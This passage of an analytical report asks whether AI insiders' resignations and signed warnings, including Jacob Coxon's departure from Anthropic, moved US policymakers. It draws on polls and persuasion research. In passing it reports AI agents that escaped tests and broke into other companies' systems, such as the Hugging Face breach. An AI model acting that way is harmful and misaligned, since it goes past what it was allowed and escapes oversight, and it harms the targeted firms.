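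The select committee that Jeffries was considering could not start work before the new House meets in January. Many of the Democrats who called for urgent action in September already described it as a task for 2027. Joe Morelle of New York, for example, wanted AI to be a top priority "in the next Congress". Neither Hawley's inquiry nor the ten representatives' letter appears to have led to a federal law by December.

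### What officials were already doing

Much of what followed Coxon's post had already begun. In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how their AI agents had escaped and hacked other companies, and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 3 September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill to have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, according to Common Dreams.

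| Subject | Before Coxon's post | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar announce their bill (3 September) | They publish the bill (23 September) |
| AI models that escaped from tests | 51 House Democrats demand answers and hearings (August) | Hawley opens an inquiry; ten representatives write to House leaders |
| Kill switch | Lieu and Moran propose a bill | Lieu promotes the same bill |
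| White House | Trump describes AI as a race with China | Trump calls the fears a hoax and repeats that AI is a race |

The superintelligence ban is the easiest of these to check. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office announced it in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, five days before Coxon resigned. The announcement already included the permanent ban, the temporary pause, the new federal agency and the 20-year prison terms. As reasons for these measures, the office cited the summer's incidents and the companies' unkept promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. Sanders had only announced the bill, but some September news reports said he had already introduced it. That error may have made the bill's later publication look like a response to Coxon.

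Sanders had wanted a pause for months. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described his 3 September demand as "renewed". The first finding in his office's March draft of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) was that leading experts and industry leaders had warned of catastrophic consequences. He was already using insiders' warnings to support legislation before Coxon's resignation added another. At most, the resignation may have brought the bill more attention and perhaps some of its endorsements from AI company employees.

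The House letter has an even weaker connection to Coxon. Its signers based their case on the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which they called "warning shots". Hawley's inquiry centred on a break-in that had been public since July. It began in the same week as Coxon's post, and the uproar may have affected its scope or when he announced it. But the break-in would have been reason enough to investigate without any resignation.

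The midterm elections gave politicians another motive to call for action. AI had become a central issue because of electricity bills and jobs, and *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quoted Sanders telling candidates that they had "got to start talking about it now". Possible presidential candidates were also publishing plans. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced one on 22 September, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order the week before to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Members who called for action that September could expect voters to reward them, whether or not Coxon had convinced them.

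His post still had an effect that these other causes do not explain well. The break-ins had been public for weeks and the election date for years, yet dozens of members spoke out within three days of the post, many in direct response to it. Some Republicans who had no part in the August letters joined them. The post also changed the subject from security failures at particular companies, which House Democrats had asked about in August, to whether AI could kill everyone, which members of both parties were discussing in September.

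Coxon's resignation clearly reached the first step on the four-step scale, public mention, and more members of Congress reacted to it than to any earlier warning. Menin's invitation brought it to the second step, though in a city council rather than Congress. It did not reach the third step, because the one major bill that followed had already been outlined and the one formal inquiry had another cause. Sharma's and Hitzig's resignations did not clearly reach the second step, so Coxon's in September drew much more attention than theirs in February, but the difference in formal results was small.

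### The autumn polls

Polls that autumn found widespread unease about AI. In a September Quinnipiac survey, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, November 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*). AP-NORC (October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*) reported that 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

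Neither result shows that Coxon changed anyone's mind. To measure a change, a pollster would have had to ask a similar sample the same question shortly before 8 September. Rethink Priorities made a comparison of this kind in 2023, but its results are a poor baseline for 2026 because they are three years old and measure everyday worry. A person who worries little about AI in daily life may still be concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

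Even a matching pair of polls would leave the cause uncertain. If concern had risen between late August and late September, the increase could have come from OpenAI's new model, Pachocki's warning, campaign advertising or continued reporting on the break-ins. A pollster could narrow this down by comparing respondents who had heard of Coxon with those who had not. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about a researcher who quit over it, so some of the difference would have existed before he resigned.

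## How observers judge whether a warning is sincere

Critics have questioned the motives of people who sign warnings about AI and of people who resign over it. They have suspected the company heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement of advertising, and Jacob Coxon of seeking publicity. Nobody can observe a motive directly, so people judge sincerity by whether a warning hurts the speaker and whether the speaker acts on it. Psychologists have studied both clues since the 1960s, mostly using warnings and advice about other subjects, such as crime and climate change.

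### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an argument about how much power the courts should have, and told some of them that it came from a convicted criminal. He persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement, which could only hurt him (Rozenberg Quarterly, *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*). Readers thought no better of criminals in general, but they could no longer attribute his position to self-interest.

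Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken refined the idea in 1978. Students in their study read a speech attacking a company for polluting a river. Some learned that the speaker had a business background, or that he was addressing the company's supporters. Others learned that he was an environmentalist speaking to environmentalists. The first group found the speech less biased and more convincing.

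The researchers separated two reasons for discounting a speaker. The first is knowledge bias, which means the speaker has a one-sided picture of the facts, as an AI researcher may if all their friends expect a catastrophe. The second is reporting bias, and only this one casts doubt on sincerity, because it means the speaker has a reason not to say what they think, as an employee may if their shares are about to vest.

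Both experiments used short messages, and participants could easily see where the speaker's interests lay, as with a criminal who would lose from stricter courts. People disagree about whether a chief executive loses anything by saying that AI could kill everyone. The experimental results are therefore harder to apply to AI warnings than the general principle that speakers are more believable when they argue against their own interests.

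### Acting on one's own advice

Climate researchers face a similar problem when they advise others to use less energy. In two large online surveys, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber found that Americans were more likely to follow such advice from scientists who limited their own carbon footprints, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016).

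In *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) then asked whether a scientist's lifestyle also affects support for public policies. In their experiment, 3,646 American adults each read about a talk in which a leading climate researcher recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. When someone in the audience asked about the researcher's own home, he described either a modest, efficient one or a large one with high energy bills.

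Participants rated the researcher's credibility, on a scale from −1 to +1, at an average of 0.51 when he had the modest home and 0.07 when he had the large one. Support for his policy fell much less, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale for five of the six policies. For the sixth, renewable energy, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the fall in credibility came from the measure itself, because one of its six items was whether his behaviour matched his advice.

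In a separate survey of 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues found that a researcher who had cut his energy use regained most of the credibility he had lost through high use, even if he had reformed only partly. If audiences treat AI researchers the same way, they will largely forgive someone who built AI for years but has since stopped.

All of these participants were reacting to an imaginary scientist. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018) instead examined what people did during a real campaign in Connecticut, in which a volunteer in each of 56 towns encouraged residents to install solar panels. Volunteers who themselves installed panels through the campaign recruited 38 percent more residents than those who did not.

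More enthusiastic volunteers might have been more likely both to install panels and to recruit well. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that some volunteers' roofs were unsuitable for panels, which is unrelated to enthusiasm. The effect remained. The estimate was 19 extra installations per town, but it is imprecise because only about 18 of the 56 volunteers had installed panels. The data were compatible with anything from 4 to 34 extra installations.

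Kraft-Todd and colleagues explain the result by what they call credibility-enhancing displays, acts that benefit people who hold a belief and leave people who don't worse off. Eating a wild mushroom is better evidence that someone thinks it is safe than only saying so. This difference in how the act affects the two groups is similar to the condition in Spence's model of signalling.

The researchers tested this explanation in an online experiment with 200 people. Participants' willingness to install solar panels averaged 5.06 on a seven-point scale if the volunteer had installed them himself and 3.97 if he had not. That difference is 0.75 standard deviations, which psychologists consider fairly large. Another 399 people also learned the volunteer's private opinion from an overheard remark. Their willingness averaged 4.89 when he believed in solar power but had no panels, and 2.46 when he had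 panels but privately doubted their benefits.

Once participants knew the volunteer's private opinion, the effect of his own panels shrank to 0.25 standard deviations. People seem to use a costly act mainly as a clue to belief, and to rely on it much less when they have a better clue. A further test with 1,206 more participants covered four less common habits, such as buying only used goods. The effect of doing what one recommends averaged 0.33 standard deviations in that test, so the result for solar panels may be unusually large.

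The volunteers who had installed solar panels were asking residents to do the same. Coxon resigned from an AI company, but he wanted governments to intervene, and few of the people who read his post had an AI job to leave. The effect on support for climate policies is therefore the closer comparison, and it was small.

### Hypocrisy as a false signal

People who warn about AI while building it are often accused of hypocrisy. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, argued that people dislike hypocrites because condemning a wrong falsely suggests that the speaker doesn't commit it. In one of their five studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, 619 participants read about misdeeds such as cheating on a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the misdeed, but only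 if they didn't know how that character behaved.

In another study, participants thought less of a person who condemned illegal downloading and then did it than of one who falsely denied doing it. The gap was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a later replication with 338 people did not clearly reproduce it. The finding most relevant to AI is about "honest hypocrites", who condemn a wrong but admit to sometimes committing it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Confessing to an unrelated fault did not make participants more lenient.

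Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei never hid that they were building AI, so the extinction statement could not mislead anyone about that. On this theory they resemble honest hypocrites. They could still mislead people by suggesting that their companies are more careful than they really are. An observer who wants to catch a false signal should therefore compare a company's safety promises with its conduct. The fact that its chief executive has warned about AI while building it is weak evidence of a false signal.

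However, researchers argued in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that admitting to a nuanced moral position can harm a person even more than hypocrisy does. Dong et al. (2021) found that whether people's hypocrisy provokes outrage depends partly on how competent they seem, even in an unrelated field, and the heads of AI companies presumably seem very competent.

Most of this research concerns everyday wrongs, such as a student cheating or a colleague missing a deadline. It is a reasonable guide to whether people will like and trust an executive who warns about AI, but a poorer guide to whether they will believe the warning, because participants did not have to decide whether cheating was dangerous.

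### Experts who take public positions

A scientist can also lose credibility by seeming to have taken a side. In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 American adults a Facebook post by Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist. In some versions he reported new evidence, and in others he called for action or a specific policy. His credibility suffered only when he recommended building more nuclear plants, not when he called for cutting emissions from coal-fired plants, one of the researchers wrote in The Conversation (*Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*).

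According to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*, the drop in the scientist's credibility was slight, and the team suspected that it was caused by his choice of policy rather than his campaigning. The experiment tested a single post, which is a mild form of advocacy, and did not cover rallies or civil disobedience.

Taking a party's side is riskier. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told half of 4,260 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. Among Donald Trump's supporters, news of the endorsement reduced trust in the journal's knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and lowered the share who asked to read its article on vaccines from 37 to 23 percent. Biden's supporters trusted the journal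 only slightly more, and hardly anyone on either side changed their view of the candidates.

Individual researchers also lose credibility when they express strong political views. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 Americans to rate fictional academics whose political posts were based on real ones. Respondents rated strongly Republican academics 39 percent less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic academics 11 percent less credible. A second sample of 2,000 people gave much the same results.

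These experiments apply to AI better than most because they involve experts, public policy and large samples of American adults. They suggest that a vague request like the one in *Pacing the Frontier* is unlikely to damage its signers' credibility. A researcher who campaigns beside Bernie Sanders may lose Republican listeners. The loss could be smaller than in Zhang's experiment as long as politicians from both parties are voicing alarm about AI, but Trump's dismissal of the fears as a hoax makes a partisan split more likely.

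People also differ in how much attention they pay to the speaker. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave participants either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable person. Participants who expected to discuss the topic later responded to the number of arguments and ignored the person's likability, while those who expected to discuss a different topic responded more to likability. A congressional aide drafting an AI bill may likewise pay more attention to Coxon's reasons than to Coxon. But the study tested likability rather than sincerity, and even a diligent aide may have to rely on the speaker when a company keeps the evidence confidential.

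### The charge that warnings are marketing

Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, argued in March 2023 that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power "serves your marketing strategy", the Los Angeles Times reported. On this reasoning, customers and investors who hear that a product could end civilisation will conclude that it is extraordinarily capable. A company may also gain from the regulation that follows such warnings. The writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the publicity about AI's dangers might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times noted that social media companies such as Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and then had a say when legislators wrote it.

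Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) collected further objections to the extinction statement. One critic, Lomas, complained that it asked policymakers to focus on reducing risk instead of calling for a pause, which could have ended OpenAI's lead. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, called it a "look at me" by software people and said that global warming and nuclear weapons were the real dangers. PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* took a mocking tone.

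The charge gives listeners a selfish explanation for the warning. Anyone who accepts it will find an executive's warning no more surprising than a criminal's plea for lenient courts, and will give it less weight. That is reasonable, but it does not prove that the executive is lying, since people can profit from saying what they believe. Rofer also objects that the danger is imaginary, but the signers could still be sincere even if she is right.

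Defenders of the warnings often point to people who gave up their shares, because a former employee with no stake in any AI company gains nothing from a higher share price. In the known cases, however, the former employees still held some shares. Coxon left Anthropic without shares but still owned some in OpenAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose his OpenAI shares but kept them. Their choices are good evidence about their own motives but weaker evidence about their former employers, because a company can exploit a fear for publicity even if the researchers who voiced it were sincere.

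Warnings from university researchers are a better answer to the claim that companies invented the danger to sell products. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have warned about AI without having a chatbot to promote. Their warnings may bring them grants, readers and invitations, but a famous computer scientist could also get those by being optimistic. The warnings also make the executives' sincerity somewhat more plausible, since an executive could have reached the same conclusion from the same research, though this doesn't explain why the executive chose to announce it.

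Another reply is that warnings invite regulation, which companies usually resist, but the strength of this reply depends on the kind of rule. A licence that costs $5 million a year is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue but could bankrupt one with $10 million, so a large company that asks for licensing may benefit from it. A limit on how capable models may become would restrict the leading companies first. Altman's support for such limits in November 2026 is therefore better evidence of concern than his general calls for regulation in 2023, although a limit might also protect a leader from being overtaken.

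### Trust in the people who run AI companies

If executives hoped that warnings would make the public trust them, they have not succeeded. In August 2026, a CNBC and Generation Lab survey asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Young People Hate AI CEOs* that 69 percent did not trust Altman, 70 percent did not trust Elon Musk and 71 percent did not trust Mark Zuckerberg. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at only 35 percent.

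More than three in four respondents did not trust Amodei, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). He has warned about AI more persistently than most of his rivals, while Nadella did not sign the extinction statement. The result is therefore some evidence against the theory that warnings are good publicity. But the survey covered only young adults, some of whom may have distrusted Amodei because they knew little about him. Someone could also think he is honest about the danger but irresponsible for adding to it. Amodei described the industry's problem as "fundamentally a crisis of trust", which he traced to decades of scepticism toward large institutions.

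The distrust extends beyond young Americans. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons have a negative view of AI companies. However, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that people trusted the makers of AI even less than the technology.

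A warning can be persuasive even when people distrust the person giving it. People had little reason to trust Walster's criminal, but he persuaded them because his argument could only hurt him. An executive whom most people distrust could likewise convince them that his own product is dangerous, if they think he loses something by saying so. The charge that such warnings are marketing is damaging because it leads people to think he loses nothing.

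### Suspicions about people who leave

Critics suspect that people who resign have motives other than concern, including resentment, a desire for fame, a better job offer and loyalty to a movement. Some of these motives are easier to check than others.

A person with a grudge would probably attack one employer and spare the rest. Geoffrey Hinton praised Google as he left. Coxon criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, but said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, which a resentful employee would have had little reason to admit. Jan Leike's case is harder to judge because he criticised OpenAI alone, after a long disagreement with its leaders. But someone who spends months losing an argument about safety is likely to feel resentful, so any resentment he felt could have come from his concern about safety.

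Observers can best check whether money was the motive by looking at what the person does next. Leike joined a competitor, while Mrinank Sharma planned to study poetry and Coxon said he was leaving the industry. Fame is harder to rule out because its benefits may take years to appear. Observers can at least check whether the person plays down flattering claims, as Coxon did when he acknowledged he had revealed no secrets.

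Some of the people who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter had ties to effective altruism, whose members have long worried about AI. In Eagly's terms, this mainly suggests a knowledge bias, which is compatible with complete sincerity. Membership can also make it easier to quit a job, because friends admire the decision and donors may help with the lost income. A resignation is then weaker evidence of concern than the same resignation by someone whose friends think it foolish. But many people presumably joined the movement because they were already worried.

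### People who agree with a warning and stay

Three Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly supported Coxon's account of the danger and kept their jobs. A sceptic might say that nobody who expected AI to kill everyone would keep working for a company that builds it.

This argument fails because staying at an AI company is unlike eating a poisonous mushroom. The mushroom poisons whoever eats it, so nobody who believes it is poisonous will eat it. But an engineer who stays at an AI company is in hardly more danger than if she left, because the company and its competitors will carry on without her. Suppose she thinks that resigning would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Even if she values her own life at $10 million, the extra safety is worth only $100 to her, far less than a month's pay, so a selfish person would stay even if she were frightened.

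An unselfish person would also consider everyone else's lives. With about eight billion people alive, a resignation that reduced the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000 would save 80,000 lives on average, which is an overwhelming reason to resign unless staying does more good. A safety researcher may well think it does. If she believes her research reduces that chance by one in 50,000, she should stay, however frightened she is. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate such small effects with any confidence, but the example shows how two people with the same fears can make opposite choices.

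The kind of work also seems to matter, and Hubinger and Coxon each made a decision that fits the job he had. Hubinger works on alignment, so he can argue that his research makes everyone safer. Coxon trained new models and could not easily have said the same. To justify that work, he would have needed to believe that someone else would do it anyway, or that it was safer for his employer to lead than for a rival to.

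The argument that employees do good by staying supports the choice that also pays best, at a company whose stock-market listing has made many employees rich. People are good at finding noble reasons to keep a lucrative job, and company heads use the same argument to justify building AI at all. This gives observers good reason to doubt that staying does as much good as employees say, but much less reason to doubt that they are afraid, since someone who felt no fear would not need to justify staying.

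Observers can ask employees who stay what they have changed and what would make them leave. An employee would be easier to believe if she named a condition for leaving in advance, such as the company releasing a model that had failed a safety test, because others could see whether she kept her word. Criticising the employer is also some evidence of sincerity, as when Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

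The solar-panel experiments are somewhat encouraging for these employees, because volunteers without panels were still persuasive when participants knew the volunteers privately believed in solar power. But participants knew this because the experimenters gave them a remark the volunteer had not meant for the public. Outsiders rarely see comparable remarks from inside an AI company unless a leak or lawsuit reveals internal messages. A researcher's worried note to a colleague, written years before anyone asked about her motives, would be better evidence of her beliefs than the fact that she still works there.

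## Which moved policymakers more

An official can believe a researcher is sincere and still do nothing about the warning, so finding out which kind of warning had more influence means comparing what officials did. Jacob Coxon gave better evidence of sincerity than the company heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement. Yet a prime minister and the president of the European Commission quoted the statement in support of new proposals, while Coxon stirred up fears that President Donald Trump dismissed as a hoax.

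### The cases side by side

The table scores each case on the scale from 1 (public mention) to 4 (law or binding rule). It covers the cases with a reasonably full record of official reactions.

| Date | Act | Personal cost | Specific request | Highest official response | Evidence that the act caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Almost none for most signers | Six-month pause on models beyond GPT-4 | 2: a senator questions witnesses about it | Strong: he described the proposal |
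| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google | Low: the last years of a career | None | 2: legislators hear his evidence | Weak: they wanted his scientific views |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Low | None | 1: two leaders quote it (2 if the Bletchley summit counts) | Strong for the speeches, weak for the summit |
| April–June 2024 | Kokotajlo's refusal, other OpenAI departures, "Right to Warn" letter | High for Kokotajlo, who expected to lose about $1.7 million; low for most letter signers | End contracts that silence staff; protect people who report risks | 3: federal whistleblower bill | Fairly strong: the sponsor's office cited such contracts |
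| February 2026 | Sharma leaves Anthropic | Probably substantial: unvested shares | None | 1 at most | None |
| February 2026 | Hitzig leaves OpenAI | Probably substantial: unvested shares | Other ways to fund free chatbots | 1 at most | None |
| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Low at most companies | US support for tools to pace AI research | 1: two representatives mention it | Strong: one issued a press release about it |
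| September 2026 | Coxon leaves Anthropic | High: all his Anthropic shares | None beyond government action | 2: a city council invites him to testify | Strong: the invitation was to him |

If the steps were evenly spaced, which they are not, the three statements would average 1.3 to 1.7, depending on the doubtful scores. The five rows that involve a resignation or refusal would average 1.4 to 1.8. That small lead depends entirely on the 2024 row, which mixes a refusal, several resignations and a signed letter. Without that row, the average for resignations and refusals would fall to between 1.0 and 1.5.

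On this record, neither signed statements nor costly refusals moved policymakers more. Resignations and refusals have had both the best and the worst results, so results vary more within each kind of act than between the two.

### What goes with a strong response

How much people gave up explains little of their influence on policymakers. Geoffrey Hinton probably gave up much less than Mrinank Sharma, but legislators have sought Hinton's advice for years and did almost nothing about Sharma. Officials seem to care more about what insiders say than about what they gave up. CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reports that Senator Josh Hawley's letter opening his inquiry referred to recent warnings by Coxon and Evan Hubinger. Hubinger had kept his job at Anthropic, but his warning was just as useful to Hawley.

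That letter is the closest link between Coxon and a formal inquiry, which would be the third step. But CyberScoop dates it to a Tuesday, apparently the day Coxon announced his resignation, so Hawley's staff had presumably done most of the work on it before his announcement.

The speaker's standing is a better guide to who gets a hearing. Bernie Sanders chose Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra for his private Senate briefing in September 2026, according to The Next Web. Tegmark's institute had organised the pause letter, and Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Even modest status can help. In a field experiment by Kalla and Broockman, congressional offices were more willing to hear from people described as donors than from ordinary constituents, although none of the donors was a well-known big spender. But Coxon, whom few people outside the industry had heard of, drew more reactions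 from Congress than the chief scientists who signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

More signatures have not brought stronger responses. The pause letter had more than 30,000 signers, but every witness the senator asked rejected its proposal. The "Right to Warn" letter had 13 and was part of the dispute that led to a bill. Politicians count supporters partly because supporters vote, and AI workers have few votes. If all 1,324 people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by early August lived in one congressional district, they would make up about 0.2 percent of its residents.

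Whether a statement makes a specific request affects the kind of response it gets more than the strength of that response. The pause letter asked for something definite, so officials could refuse it. The extinction statement and Coxon's posts made no detailed demand, which left politicians free to attach their own. Rishi Sunak used the statement to introduce a new institute, and members of Congress responded to Coxon by promoting a kill switch, a ban and a select committee. Definite requests do not always do better, as *Pacing the Frontier* and Zoë Hitzig's essay show. The complaint about OpenAI's contracts was also definite, but senators could base a bill on existing whistleblower law, while no similar model existed for an international effort to pace AI research.

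Timing best explains why Coxon's resignation had more effect than Sharma's. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, observes that the two parties in Congress now cooperate mostly in crises, and points to the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun-safety laws that followed the COVID pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Coxon resigned after a summer of AI break-ins and eight weeks before an election. *Pacing the Frontier* is again hard to explain, because it appeared after the first break-in became public but got little response from Congress. Its timing was worse than Coxon's in one respect, since Congress usually takes a long break in August.

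### An experiment with Belgian politicians

In *Demonstrating Power*, Wouters and Walgrave (2017) tested which features of a protest influence politicians. Between March and May 2015, their team surveyed 269 Belgian politicians, including 251 members of parliament and 12 ministers. The response rate was 65 percent, unusually high for politicians.

Each politician watched two fictional television reports, about a minute long, on a march for a clearer and more humane asylum procedure. The researchers kept the marchers' main demand the same but varied four features that the sociologist Charles Tilly thought gave protests their force. After each report, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how important they found the issue, how far they agreed with the marchers and how likely they were to act.

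| Feature | Strong version compared with weak version | Importance | Agreement | Intended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | More than 5,000 marchers, not about 500 | +0.35* | +0.28* | +0.44* |
| Unity | One shared message, not several | +0.28* | +0.35* | +0.35* |
| Worthiness | A calm march, not broken windows and arrests | +0.03 | +0.38* | +0.12 |
| Commitment | A second march with a third planned, not a single march | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.16 |

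The asterisks mark effects that chance is unlikely to explain. Commitment has no asterisk, although a separate analysis found that commitment made politicians more likely to mention the march to colleagues. A march strong on all four features scored 5.3 for intended action, compared with 4.2 for one weak on all four.

Signed statements show numbers, and also unity if the signers agree, while refusals show commitment. The experiment therefore seems to favour signed statements, particularly short ones. The pause letter had many signers but little unity.

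The comparison is loose, however. The committed marchers only planned to march again, and none gave up a job or a fortune. The gap between the effects of numbers and commitment is also uncertain: on intended action it is 0.28 points, with a margin of error of about 0.31, assuming the two estimates are independent. And politicians may read the size of a march as a sign of how many voters care, whereas AI researchers claim to know something that voters don't.

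Politicians' existing beliefs mattered far more than anything the marchers did. Wouters and Walgrave's model predicts an intended-action score of 9.5 for the most sympathetic kind of politician and 2.2 for the least sympathetic, a gap of more than seven points, while all four features combined had a one-point effect. The features appeared to work about equally well on politicians of every outlook.

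Officials' reactions to AI warnings show a similar divide. In 2023 Sunak treated developers' warnings about their own products as a reason to act. Trump was suspicious of such warnings. In the September 2026 post that Solender links to, he called the fears a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. These reactions differ so much that probably no feature of a warning would reconcile them.

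### What moves a legislator's vote

Two field experiments measured votes instead of intentions. In each, researchers randomly chose which state legislators would receive messages supporting a bill from volunteers, then compared how the two groups voted. *Writing Your Representatives* summarises the results. In Daniel Bergan's 2009 study of emails in New Hampshire, the contacted legislators received an average of about three messages, and support for the bill was 20 percentage points higher among them than among the others. In a 2014 Michigan study by Bergan and Rick Cole, the difference was 12 points.

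The Michigan volunteers contacted legislators by phone. Bergan (2015), in *constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, reported that the effect did not depend on the legislator's party or sex, or on how competitive the district was. He had suggested in the 2009 study that phone calls might work better than emails, in a passage quoted by Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009). The smaller effect in Michigan doesn't refute that suggestion, because the states and bills were different.

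These effects are very large for so little effort, probably partly because a state legislator may hear from almost nobody about a minor bill. Members of Congress, by contrast, hear about AI from companies, unions and campaigners every week. But the experiments suggest that a politician is easier to influence with a request to vote for a particular bill, and neither the extinction statement nor *Pacing the Frontier* named one.

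Surveys of congressional staff suggest that personal contact is valuable. In 2015 the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, asked about 190 staff what would influence a member who had not yet decided on an issue (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper, *Citizen-Centric Advocacy*, 2017).

| Form of contact | Some or a lot of influence |
|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 94% |
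| Individually written email | 92% |
| Phone call | 84% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 83% |
| Identical form email | 56% |

The gaps grow when only answers of "a lot" are counted. In a Congressional Management Foundation training presentation, 54 percent of staff said a constituent's visit would have "a lot" of influence, and 7 percent said the same of a lobbyist's visit. Staff distrust mass mailings partly because they doubt that the senders are real. Fitch and colleagues found that 47 percent of staff thought most form-email campaigns were sent without the constituent's knowledge or approval.

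A signed statement resembles a form email in that everyone signs the same text. A former researcher who visits an office and answers questions is closer to the personal contact that staff prefer. But a signer could make the same visit, so this is an argument for meeting officials, whether or not the visitor has resigned.

The surveys have two weaknesses as a guide to how policymakers respond to AI warnings. Staff may overstate how much they listen to the public, because admitting otherwise would look bad. They were also asked about constituents, whose votes their employers need, whereas Hinton and Coxon offered expertise rather than local votes. The summary of the Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017) reports that 91 percent of staff wanted to know how a bill would affect their district or state, but only 9 percent often received that information. Human extinction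 would affect every district equally, while data centres and electricity bills are easier to discuss in local terms. This may be one reason the House leadership scheduled a data-centre bill in September 2026 and nothing broader.

### What officials say changed their minds

Legislators cite incidents more often than resignations when explaining why they want to regulate AI. In September 2026 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for assessing AI systems. Solender reported that they wrote that attacks by AI agents "have removed lingering doubts" about the harm such agents could do. The ten House members' letter that week also relied on such incidents, according to FedScoop. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* that the proposed ban followed a series of AI-powered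 cyberattacks.

Other policymakers were responding to the companies. Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". He evidently thought it mattered that the industry was not resisting. The senior Democrat who found Coxon's predictions too extreme to be credible shows that the most alarming message isn't always the most persuasive.

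Policymakers' public explanations may not fully reflect what moved them, since a senator can defend a bill more easily by pointing to a documented break-in than by saying that a young researcher frightened them. Solender also reported that the warnings had renewed interest in existing proposals, including a broad AI bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. Policymakers may have drawn their reasons from the incidents and their sense of urgency from Coxon.

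Resigning does have one practical advantage with officials. It frees a researcher to testify as an independent witness, which current employees often can't do. The Straits Times reported that former researchers Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, were expected at the New York City Council's hearing on 5 October 2026. OpenAI, Google and Meta were sending policy staff, and Anthropic was sending the head of the team that tests its models for dangers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to come only after the council speaker's office warned that they could be subpoenaed. The speaker, Julie Menin, had also sponsored a bill to give whistleblowers part of any fines recovered from AI companies.

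### Why the cases cannot settle the question

Eight cases are too few to separate the possible effects of cost, standing, numbers, specificity and timing. Even if each of these five factors were only high or low, they could combine in 32 ways, and the table could include at most eight. It has no case, for example, of an unknown researcher giving up a fortune in a quiet month to ask for a vote on a particular bill.

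Concern about AI has also risen since 2023, so later warnings reached officials who were more willing to respond. If Coxon had written the same posts in March 2023, before any AI agent had broken into another company's systems, Congress might have ignored them. Simply comparing his resignation with Hinton's would therefore overstate Coxon's influence, because some of the difference comes from the three years between them.

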